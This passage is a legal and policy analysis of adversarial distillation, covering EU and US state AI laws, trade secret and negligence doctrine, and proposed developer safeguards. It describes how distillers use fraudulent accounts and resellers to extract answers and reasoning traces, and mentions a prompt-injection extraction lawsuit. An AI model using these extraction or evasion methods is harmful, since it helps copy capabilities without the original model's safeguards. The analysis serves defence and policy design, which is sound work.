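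If Moonshot rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model, the data centre would be over the threshold. But the rule wouldn't prevent Moonshot from sending millions of prompts to Claude through a reseller, because Moonshot would be buying answers rather than renting chips.

The rule could still affect distillation indirectly. Chinese developers need chips to train on the answers they collect, so with fewer chips they may be able to do less with those answers. But a chip shortage also gives them more reason to buy answers. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

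### Responsibility along the route

A developer that shares control with others has a good excuse for not stopping distillation only when someone else has the evidence and the developer can't influence what they do with it. Purchased conversation logs come close to this case, because the developer can't see the sale and has no contract with the buyer.

Limited visibility is a poor excuse on the developer's own API. A reseller can supply a false name and address, but the developer still receives the prompts and a record of how each account behaves. Anthropic can only have counted campaigns for which it could see some of the evidence. Legal limits on sharing information may excuse it for not warning OpenAI about a campaign, but they don't prevent it from closing fraudulent accounts on its own API. Weak American sanctions don't excuse inaction either, since the government often needs the developer's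 records before it can punish anyone.

Cloud hosts and routing services are between these extremes. On Bedrock, Amazon has most of the evidence of distillation and should be mainly responsible for examining it. But Anthropic decides whether Amazon may sell Claude and on what terms. A chemical manufacturer that never meets its final buyers can still refuse to supply wholesalers that don't check them. Anthropic could similarly require Amazon to run detection software and OpenRouter to verify its customers, though a small developer might lack the bargaining power to insist on this. If Anthropic required these checks and Amazon neglected them, most of the fault would be Amazon's.

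## What law and company policy already require of developers

Anthropic and Amazon can settle by contract who looks for distillers on Amazon's cloud. But none of the main laws on advanced AI models in the European Union or the United States expressly requires a developer to stop competitors from distilling its models. EU law comes closest, with a security duty that might cover distillation through fraudulent accounts. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with stolen weights.

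### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing it a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

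The Act doesn't define "adequate". One of its recitals (introductory notes that courts use to interpret a law) mentions model theft, unauthorised access and "circumvention of safety measures". A regulator could argue that these terms cover a distiller who opens thousands of accounts under false names. The developer would reply that cybersecurity means keeping intruders out of its systems, and that a distiller only uses the product as other customers do.

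The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, as CSET notes, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories promise enough security to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. The detailed measures mostly concern model weights. They cover unreleased weights, the interfaces that give access to them, and disloyal staff, according to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

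The code therefore clearly applies to a stolen weights file, but only arguably to distillation. Even if it does cover distillation, a developer would have to act only if distillation made a systemic risk unacceptable, for example by spreading the ability to build biological weapons, and not merely because it was losing customers to a cheaper rival.

The code also exempts developers from applying these security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. If a Chinese company distilled an American model, overtook it and published the weights, the American developer could stop protecting the original without breaking the code. This makes sense if the aim is to contain dangerous abilities, since anyone could now get them for free. But it would also reduce the security obligations of a developer whose own weak safeguards helped create the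 open rival.

### Three state laws about weights

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer.

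New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use the same phrase. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical. "Unreleased model weights" could mean any weights the developer hasn't published, or only those of a model not yet on sale, but a distiller takes no weights in either case.

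The reporting rules have the same gap. In New York, developers will have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic would not have had to report 24,000 fraudulent accounts under this rule.

The frameworks must also describe how a developer reduces catastrophic risks, and one could argue that this covers distillation. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve "a frontier model" doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. An incident in which a distilled model gave that help would apparently count only if that model was itself a frontier model.

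Many distilled models would fall below the American and EU thresholds for training computation. A common estimate of that computation is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶ and a third of the 10²⁵ above which the EU presumes systemic risk, although the Commission can designate a model below that level because of its abilities.

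Adding the teacher model's computing would hardly change this. An EU recital counts computing used to generate synthetic data, but generating 400 billion tokens with a teacher that has 100 billion active parameters would add only 8 × 10²² operations, assuming two operations per parameter for each token. That is less than 1 per cent of the European threshold. Distillation reduces the computing a developer needs to reach a given ability, so a threshold based on computing is poorly suited to identifying distilled models.

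New York's original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, had a better rule that lawmakers have since removed. It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, as A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The rule applied only if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A distilled model as cheap to train as R1, whose final training cost about $6 million by Epoch AI's estimates, would have met that condition.

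That clause regulated the student model, but other early provisions came closer to requiring the teacher's developer to have safeguards. The original Act called for reasonable protections against "unauthorized access to, or misuse of" frontier models, "including by sophisticated actors", according to the New York State Senate's text. The first print of the bill, also from the Senate, would have made developers describe how they tested whether a model could help create a more dangerous one.

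An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced all of this before the Act had taken effect, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the new definition of a frontier model tracks California's. The legislature probably meant to align the two states' rules, not to let developers ignore distillation. But a court would find it hard to read a protection back into the Act after lawmakers had deleted it.

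| Law | Applies from | What must be secure | Extraction through ordinary access | When a distilled model is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | The model and its infrastructure | Arguable | If its own abilities are high enough, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Unreleased weights | Not mentioned | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | Unreleased weights | Not mentioned | Above 10²⁶ operations |
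| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Unreleased weights | Not mentioned | Above 10²⁶ operations |

The state laws could still make a promise about distillation binding. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework will face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Starting in 2028, Illinois will add a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If Anthropic wrote into its framework that it would close fraudulent accounts within a day, a state could penalise it for taking a month. The risk of a penalty also gives developers a reason to leave such promises out.

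New York and Illinois give injured people no right to sue under these laws, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* confirms for Illinois. New York's Act leaves other legal duties in place, so someone hurt by a distilled model could still try to sue for negligence. The Act also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else, most naturally the distiller, was responsible.

### What a developer must prove against a distiller

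Trade secret law is the type of intellectual property law that developers could most plausibly use against distillers. Sokhansanj rules out copyright because distillation doesn't copy a model's code, and model-written text without enough human authorship has no copyright to infringe. He also thinks patents are a poor fit, since copying a model's answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a developer suing a distiller has to establish three things:

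1. It had information that was valuable because others didn't know it and couldn't readily find it out.
2. It took reasonable measures to keep that information secret.
3. The distiller acquired the information by improper means, or used it knowing that someone else had.

The hardest step in a trade secret claim is the first, identifying a secret that the distiller took. The trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler writes in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that weights and training methods easily qualify as secrets. A distiller gets neither, but Tishler describes a theory in which the secret is everything the model has learned, which the developer makes available only through controlled access. However, the distiller receives answers and trains a different set of weights, so it may end up with similar abilities without ever possessing what the first model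 learned.

At the third step, the law distinguishes improper means from reverse engineering. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) explain that a company may buy a rival's engine and take it apart to learn how to build one. A distiller can argue that studying a model's answers is also reverse engineering. However, the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so opening accounts under false names weakens that defence considerably.

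Breaking the developer's terms is less clearly improper. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) suggests that courts might treat prompts that violate a platform's terms as improper because the Act covers the breach of an existing duty. But the Act refers to a duty to maintain secrecy, and a customer who promises not to build a competing model has not necessarily promised to keep the answers secret. Tishler considers the question open.

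### Forty-three million insurance quotes

The most useful precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, which a federal appeals court in Atlanta decided in 2020. Compulife had a database of life insurance prices and let the public get individual quotes from it on a website. A competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days.

Anyone could have looked up any one of those quotes, but the court held that taking so many could be improper because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". It sent the case back for a new decision, and in 2024 upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated Compulife's trade secrets.

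Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to adversarial distillation. The volumes are comparable. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba average about 1.6 million exchanges a day, far more than a person could type. Sokhansanj disagrees because *Compulife* concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code.

Sokhansanj has the better argument about ordinary answers, because a distiller obtains text the model wrote on request, while Compulife's competitor obtained a copy of part of an existing database. *Compulife* helps a developer show that automated collection was improper, but the developer must still identify the secret that the distiller collected. That would be easier if the distiller had extracted hidden reasoning traces.

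A case about an AI model might have clarified this. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway, alleging that Pathway had extracted information from OpenEvidence's system through prompt injection, in which a user writes a prompt that gets a model to ignore its instructions. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) predicted that the lawsuit would test whether such extraction was lawful reverse engineering.

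OpenEvidence later dropped its trade secret and copyright claims, so the court never decided whether prompt injection was improper. Its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. Sokhansanj mentions a jailbreaking case, possibly this one, that settled before any ruling on the merits. Tishler told the New York Times in June 2026 that it was "not clear" whether distillation was illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

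Prosecutors have had more success with ordinary theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and training systems, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business association. Ding took confidential documents from inside the company, so the jury didn't have to consider whether a model's answers could be secret.

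Even with a valid trade secret, a developer would have trouble proving how another company used its model's answers. Tishler gives the example of a company that admits sending millions of prompts but says it used the answers only to check its own model. The developer's logs would look much the same either way, so it would need the other company's internal records. An American court could order an American defendant to produce those records but would struggle to get them from China.

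Companies that did no distilling might also be liable. Tishler imagines a start-up that builds a product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's maker had distilled it from a closed one. A user of a trade secret can be liable if it knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained the secret improperly. After a year of public accusations, an American company building on Kimi or DeepSeek might find it harder to claim ignorance, though this would matter only if the courts accepted that there was a trade secret.

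### What weak safeguards cost the developer

A company loses trade secret protection if it doesn't take reasonable measures to keep its information secret, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* explains. Losing that protection is the clearest legal consequence a developer already faces for weak safeguards.

Suppose two developers hide their models' reasoning traces. One checks who its customers are, blocks prompts that try to extract the traces and closes the accounts that keep trying. The other notices thousands of new accounts extracting traces and does nothing. A rival collects traces from both. The first developer can still argue that its traces were secret, because reasonable measures needn't be perfect. The second may lose its case just because it ignored those accounts, even if the rival lied about its identity.

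If somebody then uses the rival's model to attack a hospital, the second developer's defeat doesn't help the hospital, because the court has decided only that the developer can't recover its own loss. Similarly, a home insurer may refuse to pay for a burglary if the householder left the door unlocked, but that refusal doesn't make the householder owe the neighbours anything.

This rule is a poor way to prevent harm to outsiders. A careless developer loses its claim, so the distiller escapes liability for taking trade secrets and the people at risk get no protection. The rule encourages good safeguards only to the extent that the developer expects to sue and win, which is not very likely against a company in China.

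Reasonable measures may also become more demanding. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, foresee a possible arms race in which companies must keep improving their protections because AI makes more information easy to discover, and they warn that companies could spend too much as a result. A developer might spend the extra money on checks that inconvenience honest customers, even when only its own commercial secret is at stake.

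### What the companies' frameworks promise

Developers had published frameworks for managing severe risks before any law required them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 as the versions in force in November 2025. The security rules in these frameworks dealt mainly with theft of model weights.

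Anthropic's policy required a level of protection called ASL-3 for models that could seriously help someone build biological or similar weapons. The security had to stop most attackers, including criminal gangs and corporate spies, from stealing the weights, but it did not have to stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind recommended stronger protection against the removal of weights as a model's dangerous abilities grew. OpenAI required stronger security controls for models it rated "High" in a dangerous ability.

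ASL-3 security was therefore aimed at a rival's spies, not at a rival collecting Claude's answers through fake accounts.

The frameworks also required safeguards against misuse of models already on sale. These safeguards might block a distiller who asked how to make a pathogen. They would be much less likely to stop one who collected millions of ordinary programming answers, although a model trained on those answers might become better at writing malicious software.

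Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with a rewritten version on 24 February 2026, the day after it disclosed the first three distillation campaigns. It announced its main measures against distillation separately, in the February post and again in October. A published claim about safeguards carries some legal risk wherever it appears, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about security. But California's penalty for breaking a framework applies only to what is in the framework.

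### What the companies actually do

The leading developers already do more against distillation than these laws clearly require. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all leave China off their lists of places where customers may use their APIs. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies in places it doesn't serve.

These bans do little without identity checks. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. It said one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a reseller would need 1,000 documents to verify 1,000 organisations in that period. Anthropic was more selective in February 2026, when it tightened checks on the programmes that distillers had exploited.

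The companies have also come to treat reasoning traces similarly. OpenAI hid them when it released o1 in September 2024. Anthropic showed customers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full traces in February 2025, but switched to summaries for most of Claude 4's reasoning that May. Google replaced Gemini's full traces with summaries the same month.

Other measures are newer. Anthropic announced its filter against trace extraction and its usage caps only in October.

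### When a common practice becomes a standard

A court deciding whether a company was negligent can consider what similar companies normally do. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, departing from an industry's custom is evidence of negligence and following it is evidence of reasonable care, but neither is conclusive.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey after their crews missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owners responsible because radios were cheap and useful, and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

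Enough of the leading closed-model developers now refuse service to banned regions, close fraudulent accounts and hide full reasoning traces that these practices count as evidence of industry custom. If an American company sold a model as capable as Claude, showed every customer its full traces and ignored thousands of linked accounts, someone injured by a model distilled from it could point to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to show that the company had neglected well-known precautions.

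The evidence of an industry custom is weaker for strict identity checks, because companies apply them to different customers and products. Anthropic's October filters are too recent to show a custom, and one company's practice wouldn't establish one anyway. Publishers of open-weight models couldn't follow most of these practices, so a court would probably compare closed-model developers only with one another.

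A court should also ask why developers adopted these practices. If they hide traces mainly to protect their lead over competitors, a company that shows its traces may be taking a commercial risk without being careless about safety. Anthropic has given both commercial and safety reasons for its measures, so its practice is more relevant to a negligence case than a purely commercial precaution would be.

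Industry custom helps a court decide whether a developer was careful enough, but only after the court has found that the developer owed the injured person a duty of care. Custom may matter sooner in trade secret cases, which don't require such a duty. As more developers hide their models' reasoning traces and close suspicious accounts, a developer that does neither will find it harder to persuade a judge that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

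## How a duty of reasonable safeguards could be written

A legislature can create a duty of care that AI developers owe to strangers, even if no court ever finds that one exists. It would first have to decide what developers must guard against, and existing definitions of adversarial distillation differ.

The Frontier Model Forum describes malicious actors who copy a model's abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures, often by breaking the developer's terms. CNAS's definition requires unauthorised access, at scale, to develop models for a foreign adversary or for organisations under its jurisdiction. CNAS says the House Select Committee on China has a narrower definition, tied to a list of access violations. CNAS uses those violations only as examples, so that its definition still applies when distillers change their methods. H.R. 8283, the bill to punish foreign distillers,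 also lists violations, but the text the U.S. House published in April sets no minimum scale.

Suppose a university laboratory in Shanghai buys access to GPT through a reseller, collects 5,000 answers and trains a small translation model on them.

| Definition | What makes distillation wrongful | Does the laboratory's project count? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Malicious actors copy abilities, often against the terms and without the safety measures | Probably not, because nothing suggests malice |
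| House Select Committee, as CNAS describes it | One of a list of access violations | Probably, because the laboratory got round a ban on Chinese customers |
| H.R. 8283, as introduced | Getting round controls, using false credentials or breaking terms against training, at any scale | Yes |
| CNAS | Unauthorised access at scale that benefits a foreign adversary | Probably not, because 5,000 answers is hardly "at scale" |

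These definitions suit officials who are deciding whom to accuse after an investigation. A developer has to decide while the prompts are arriving, when it can't see malice or a link to a foreign government. Its duty should therefore depend on the signs it can see. These include some of the evidence from which H.R. 8283 would let officials infer a distiller's purpose, such as coordinated accounts and a concentration on particular skills. The developer can't compare the queries with the development of a rival's model until it knows about that model.

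H.R. 8283 also excludes any training that the model's owner has authorised. This exclusion makes sense in a law against distillers, but in a duty on developers it would create a loophole, because a developer could shrink its obligations by dropping its ban on training. Permission doesn't make a dangerous ability safer for outsiders to have, so a developer that lets another company distil one should have to check how that company will control it. Control is easier if the distilled model stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can still apply its filters.

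The duty could therefore cover large-scale collection of answers from models whose dangerous abilities aren't already available in open models. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study whether distillation improves such abilities, whether safeguards survive it, whether open-weight models already offer the same help, and which kinds of access matter most. The findings would show which models the duty should cover.

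### Guaranteeing a result or taking precautions

Lawmakers could make a developer liable whenever someone extracts a dangerous ability from its model, no matter how careful the developer was. Similarly, American law generally makes a company pay for damage from its blasting even if it took every precaution. Such a duty of result is simple to state, and it lets the company choose the cheapest way to prevent harm.

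A duty to prevent distillation altogether would work badly, because a developer can't guarantee that result unless it stops selling the model. It can't see who buys conversation logs, and IAPS notes that commercial proxy services sit "outside any company's control".

A duty of result would also punish developers for finding distillers. The developer's logs are often the only evidence that someone has distilled a model, whereas a neighbour whose windows are broken by a quarry's explosives can see the damage. A developer that searched hard and reported 25,000 fraudulent accounts could therefore owe a large sum that it would have avoided by not looking.

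A duty of conduct would instead require particular precautions. A developer that took them would not be at fault if a distiller still got through. But developers might follow an outdated list without checking whether it worked. A detailed public list would also help distillers, which is why CNAS wants CAISI to leave detection methods out of its guidance. The law could, for example, require developers to find accounts under common control, while confidential standards updated by a regulator specify the exact signals.

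Regulators could still measure results by running mock distillation campaigns. CNAS suggests that developers jointly commission "white-hat" tests, in which hired experts attack a company's defences with its permission. A developer that missed a mock campaign would have to fix the weakness, but wouldn't automatically be liable for every real campaign.

### The voluntary proposals

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends that AI companies detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. It also recommends that they compare evidence with other developers, cloud hosts and routing services.

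One of the advisory's warning signs is a subscription used far more than its price would suggest. The agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a $200 monthly subscription produces answers that would cost $5,000 through the API, several people or a program may be using it. Besides the round-the-clock use mentioned earlier, the advisory's signs include sudden changes in an account's identifying details, according to Help Net Security. These signs justify a closer look but don't prove distillation, because a software company that leaves a programming agent running all night might show some of them.

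The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's output, though they acknowledge that it can make answers less accurate. It is an odd choice because computer scientists designed it to hide any one person's record in a dataset. A distiller wants the model's general skill, and noise that hides one record may leave that skill intact.

CNAS proposes that large companies exchange warnings through an industry forum. It also proposes that CAISI publish best practices for smaller, specialised developers on verifying business customers, limiting how fast those customers can send requests and spotting unusual use. Distillers might target these developers, which may not have adequate defences. CNAS gives the examples of World Labs, which makes models of three-dimensional spaces, and Chai Discovery, which makes models for designing drugs.

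The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced on 22 October, would give a similar task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI. NIST would work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. According to MeriTalk, it would have 180 days after the bill became law to start consulting companies, and a year to publish the standards once they were written. The bill sets no deadline for writing them, so they could take years.

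The bill defines industry broadly enough to include cloud hosts as well as developers, and it excludes companies based in China. But the definition covers businesses, so academic researchers and ordinary customers might have little say in standards whose costs they would share.

H.R. 8283 would have the Commerce Department publish best practices within 210 days and open a confidential channel for developers to report attacks. Like the other proposals, it would not require developers to do anything. Voluntary standards could still become the basis of a duty, because a legislature could later make them mandatory and a court could treat ignoring them as evidence of carelessness.

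### What developers would have to do

The table lists the main precautions a duty could include, with what each would cost people who aren't distilling anything.

| Precaution | Cost to privacy | Cost to access | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer verification that gets stricter with volume and model ability | Developers hold more identity documents, which hackers could steal | People without accepted documents lose access | Testers can't easily pose as ordinary customers |
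| Monitoring of prompts and accounts | Developers keep and search more conversations | Unusual but honest customers face checks | Large evaluations can look like distillation |
| Hidden reasoning traces | None | Customers can't check the model's working | Researchers lose evidence of how models reason |
| Deadlines for acting on suspicious accounts | Little | Hasty decisions shut out honest customers | Experiments may stop halfway |
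| Incident reports to a regulator | Small, if reports leave out prompts | Little | None, and published summaries would help |
| Sharing of warning signs | Other companies learn about a customer they have never served | One mistake could cost a customer several models | A wrongly flagged researcher can't compare models |
| Outside audits | Auditors may see customers' data | Somewhat higher prices | None, and published findings would help |

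A law that requires customer verification above a certain volume of use could easily set the threshold too high or too low. The accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days. At Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is about 8 million to 19 million tokens a month. If the law required identity documents only above 20 million tokens a month, the average account would not have been checked. A threshold of 5 million would have caught it, but probably also many ordinary programmers. A better rule would add up the use of accounts that share a payment method or show coordinated behavior, and apply the threshold to the total.

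Developers shouldn't treat a disguised location as proof of distillation, since a Chinese dissident has good reason to hide theirs. Similarly, under H.R. 8283, a company that only disguises people's locations so that they can use the internet for free expression would not count as a seller of fraudulent accounts.

The Frontier Model Forum says every distillation method it describes also has benign uses, so monitoring can't rely on prompts alone. For example, a distiller may ask a model to grade answers and explain its grades, in order to copy how it judges quality, but a researcher testing a new model might also send thousands of requests like these.

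Deadlines matter because large campaigns move quickly. The campaign described in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, so a developer that waited 30 days after identifying it would answer about 19 million more prompts. The deadline should run from the day staff identify a group of linked accounts, not from the first odd prompt. The law would also have to limit how long a flagged group can wait for review, or a developer could avoid the deadline by never finishing its investigation. Customers who lose access would need a quick appeal to a person who can restore it.

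An incident report should give the number of accounts and exchanges, the skills the distiller tried to copy, the evidence identifying the distiller, and how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed. That last figure would help a regulator judge whether detection was improving, which it couldn't do from the number of exchanges alone. The law could encourage honest reporting by not treating a report as an admission of fault.

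Companies need limits on what they share and how they use what they receive. CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users and commercial information unrelated to the threat. A developer that receives a warning about an account should also have to do its own check before closing it, so that other companies don't repeat one company's mistake. Sokhansanj wants a targeted exemption from antitrust law for this kind of sharing. Congress would need to decide whether to grant one before making sharing compulsory.

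### When a precaution is worth its cost

American negligence law offers a way to choose between precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A party that fails to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

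Few precautions remove the whole risk, so the more useful comparison is between the cost and the part of the expected loss that the precaution prevents:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it. As an example with invented figures, suppose an identity check costs a developer $30 million a year, and misuse of a distilled model would cost outsiders $400 million.

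| What happens | Chance of the harm | Expected loss prevented | Cost of the check | Is it due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check stops some copiers | Falls from 60% to 45% | $60 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Most copiers switch to another route | Falls from 60% to 57% | $12 million | $30 million | No |
| Four developers all adopt the check | Falls from 60% to 20% | $160 million | $120 million | Yes |

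The break-even point for a single developer is a fall of 7.5 percentage points, because 7.5 per cent of $400 million is $30 million. If copiers move to a competitor, the check achieves a smaller fall than that, and a court that judged each of the four developers separately might excuse them all. Yet the four checks together would prevent more harm than they cost, which is a strong reason to set a common rule by law instead of waiting for lawsuits. That reason is weaker if copiers can get equally good answers from a fifth supplier that the law doesn't cover.

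The cost should include what honest customers lose. If the single developer's check also cost its customers $35 million in delays and abandoned projects, the total cost would be $65 million, more than the check's $60 million benefit.

The loss, by contrast, should include only harm to outsiders. US authorities estimate that adversarial distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars in revenue each year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The lost revenue gives the companies a reason to pay for safeguards, but it doesn't show that they owe safeguards to anyone else. The loss should also exclude harm that the copier's model would have caused without distillation. If that harm made up half of the $400 million, the check would prevent an expected loss of $30 million, which equals its cost.

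Nobody knows the real figures, and a developer and its critics could each choose numbers that suited them. The test is still useful for cheap precautions. Spending $2 million a year to link and close fraudulent accounts, for example, would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $400 million loss by more than half a percentage point. Lawmakers could require measures like that now. They would need better evidence to require strict identity checks for every customer, which mock campaigns or the study Sokhansanj proposes could supply.

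### Altering answers in secret

Silently altering a customer's answers is the hardest of the agencies' recommendations to justify. It is also unclear how sure a developer should be before doing so. The advisory's summary recommends it for "suspected" distillation attempts, but *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the advice as applying to "high-confidence malicious" requests.

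According to Help Net Security's account of the full advisory, a developer that only suspects distillation can change the style of its answers, show less reasoning or reach a correct answer by a different route. It can also move the customer to a less capable model without saying so, which means a customer could secretly get a worse product on suspicion alone. Once the developer has confirmed malicious distillation, it can alter the answers without notice.

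The best argument for secrecy is that closing an account warns the distiller, who can open another within minutes. A distiller that doesn't know its answers are being altered goes on paying for data that may damage its model. Even the possibility of altered answers creates work, because a distiller that thinks 5 per cent of a million answers might be bad has to check them all or accept the errors. Announcing each change would remove most of this effect.

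But the agencies say distillers already check for defensive changes, and published experiments suggest that some can recover much of what they lose. Honest customers are less likely to check, which strengthens The Next Web's objection about wrongly suspected customers. An engineer who doesn't check may build something based on a weaker model's calculation.

Secrecy also hides the developer's own mistakes. When a developer wrongly closes an account, the customer complains and the developer learns of the error. But a customer who doesn't know their answers are being altered can't appeal, so the same mistake can continue for months. In the earlier example of a detector that flags about 11 honest accounts for every distilling one, most of the customers getting altered answers would be honest.

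Planting errors in a model's answers to defend against distillation could hurt people who have never used the developer's product. If a distiller trained on wrong medical answers and sold its model to clinics, the defence would harm patients, in addition to the harm from distillation itself. A duty meant to protect outsiders shouldn't encourage developers to plant such errors.

The agencies say developers should tell AI safety researchers and independent evaluators when they change a model. That helps researchers the developer knows, but not those who test a model anonymously to see what ordinary customers get. A distiller could also pose as a researcher to find out about the changes.

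A law could allow developers who suspect distillation to hide a model's reasoning or vary the style of its answers, as long as the answers remain correct and just as useful. It should forbid them to make answers false. Before secretly switching a customer to a weaker model, a developer should need evidence beyond the prompts, such as stolen payment details, and a member of staff should review the case. After a few days, the developer should have to close the account or restore full service. A customer who turned out to be honest should get an explanation and a refund.

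Developers would also need to state in their terms that they may restrict answers in this way. A company that charges for one model while secretly supplying another might violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices and still applies despite any advisory from security agencies.

### Researchers and small developers

A volume threshold would spare many academic projects without a special exemption, because they need relatively few answers. The Shanghai laboratory's 5,000 answers are under 1 per cent of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small models. A law could leave collections of that size alone, provided that developers counted the use of linked accounts together.

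Larger research projects would need an exemption, so that developers would not be penalised for serving them. To qualify, a researcher could register a name, a purpose and a maximum number of queries, and agree not to release a model with dangerous abilities. But distillers have already exploited Anthropic's programmes for education and security research, so they could easily abuse an exemption that relied on an applicant's word.

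Developers shouldn't be the only ones who decide who qualifies, because they could refuse researchers who criticise them. A university could vouch for its own staff, and CAISI or an independent panel could vouch for people without an institution. Researchers who test how a model treats ordinary customers could register with that panel without telling the developer which accounts they use. The panel would intervene if the developer mistook them for distillers.

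A model's abilities are a better basis for the duty than its developer's size. Exempting small developers based on revenue would be simple but could miss serious risks. A company with 30 employees might sell a model that is unusually good at designing toxins, and low revenue wouldn't make that model less useful to a distiller. Under a duty based on ability, small developers would have to protect dangerous models but would have no new obligations for ordinary ones.

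Those developers could still comply more cheaply. One that sells only through Amazon could rely on Amazon's identity checks and monitoring, if Amazon agreed to act on what it found. Others could use shared detection software or join the industry forum at a reduced fee. If a developer couldn't afford even these measures, it might have to withhold the most dangerous abilities from general sale. That would hurt competition, and it is justified only if the danger is well established.

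### A safe harbour and its limits

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions, so a developer would know in advance how much precaution is enough. Without one, a developer could spend $30 million on a recognised precaution and still be sued for not spending $50 million.

Since 2018, Ohio law has let companies sued there by data breach victims defend themselves by showing that their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. If NIST publishes standards on distillation, a legislature could give developers who follow them a similar defence. The defence would give developers a reason to adopt the standards, which the AI Cyber Defense Act would leave voluntary.

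The protection should depend on whether a developer enforces its policy. American copyright law protects internet providers from some claims over their customers' piracy if they have a policy of cutting off repeat offenders and reasonably implement it. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), a federal appeals court held that Cox had lost this protection because it had not carried out its policy in any consistent or meaningful way. A developer that closed fraudulent accounts but knowingly let the same customers back in should lose its protection too.

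Full immunity for developers that follow the standards would be risky if AI companies had written them. Weak standards would leave injured people worse off than they are now, when they can at least try to sue for negligence. It would be safer to presume that a developer was careful if it followed the standards and passed an outside audit. An injured person could then rebut that presumption with evidence that the developer knew of a distillation campaign and failed to act.

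The safe harbour should cover only claims that a developer failed to stop distillation. A customer harmed by secretly altered answers should still be able to sue. The standards would also need to expire, perhaps two years after publication, because a developer could otherwise keep its protection by using defences that distillers had learned to defeat.
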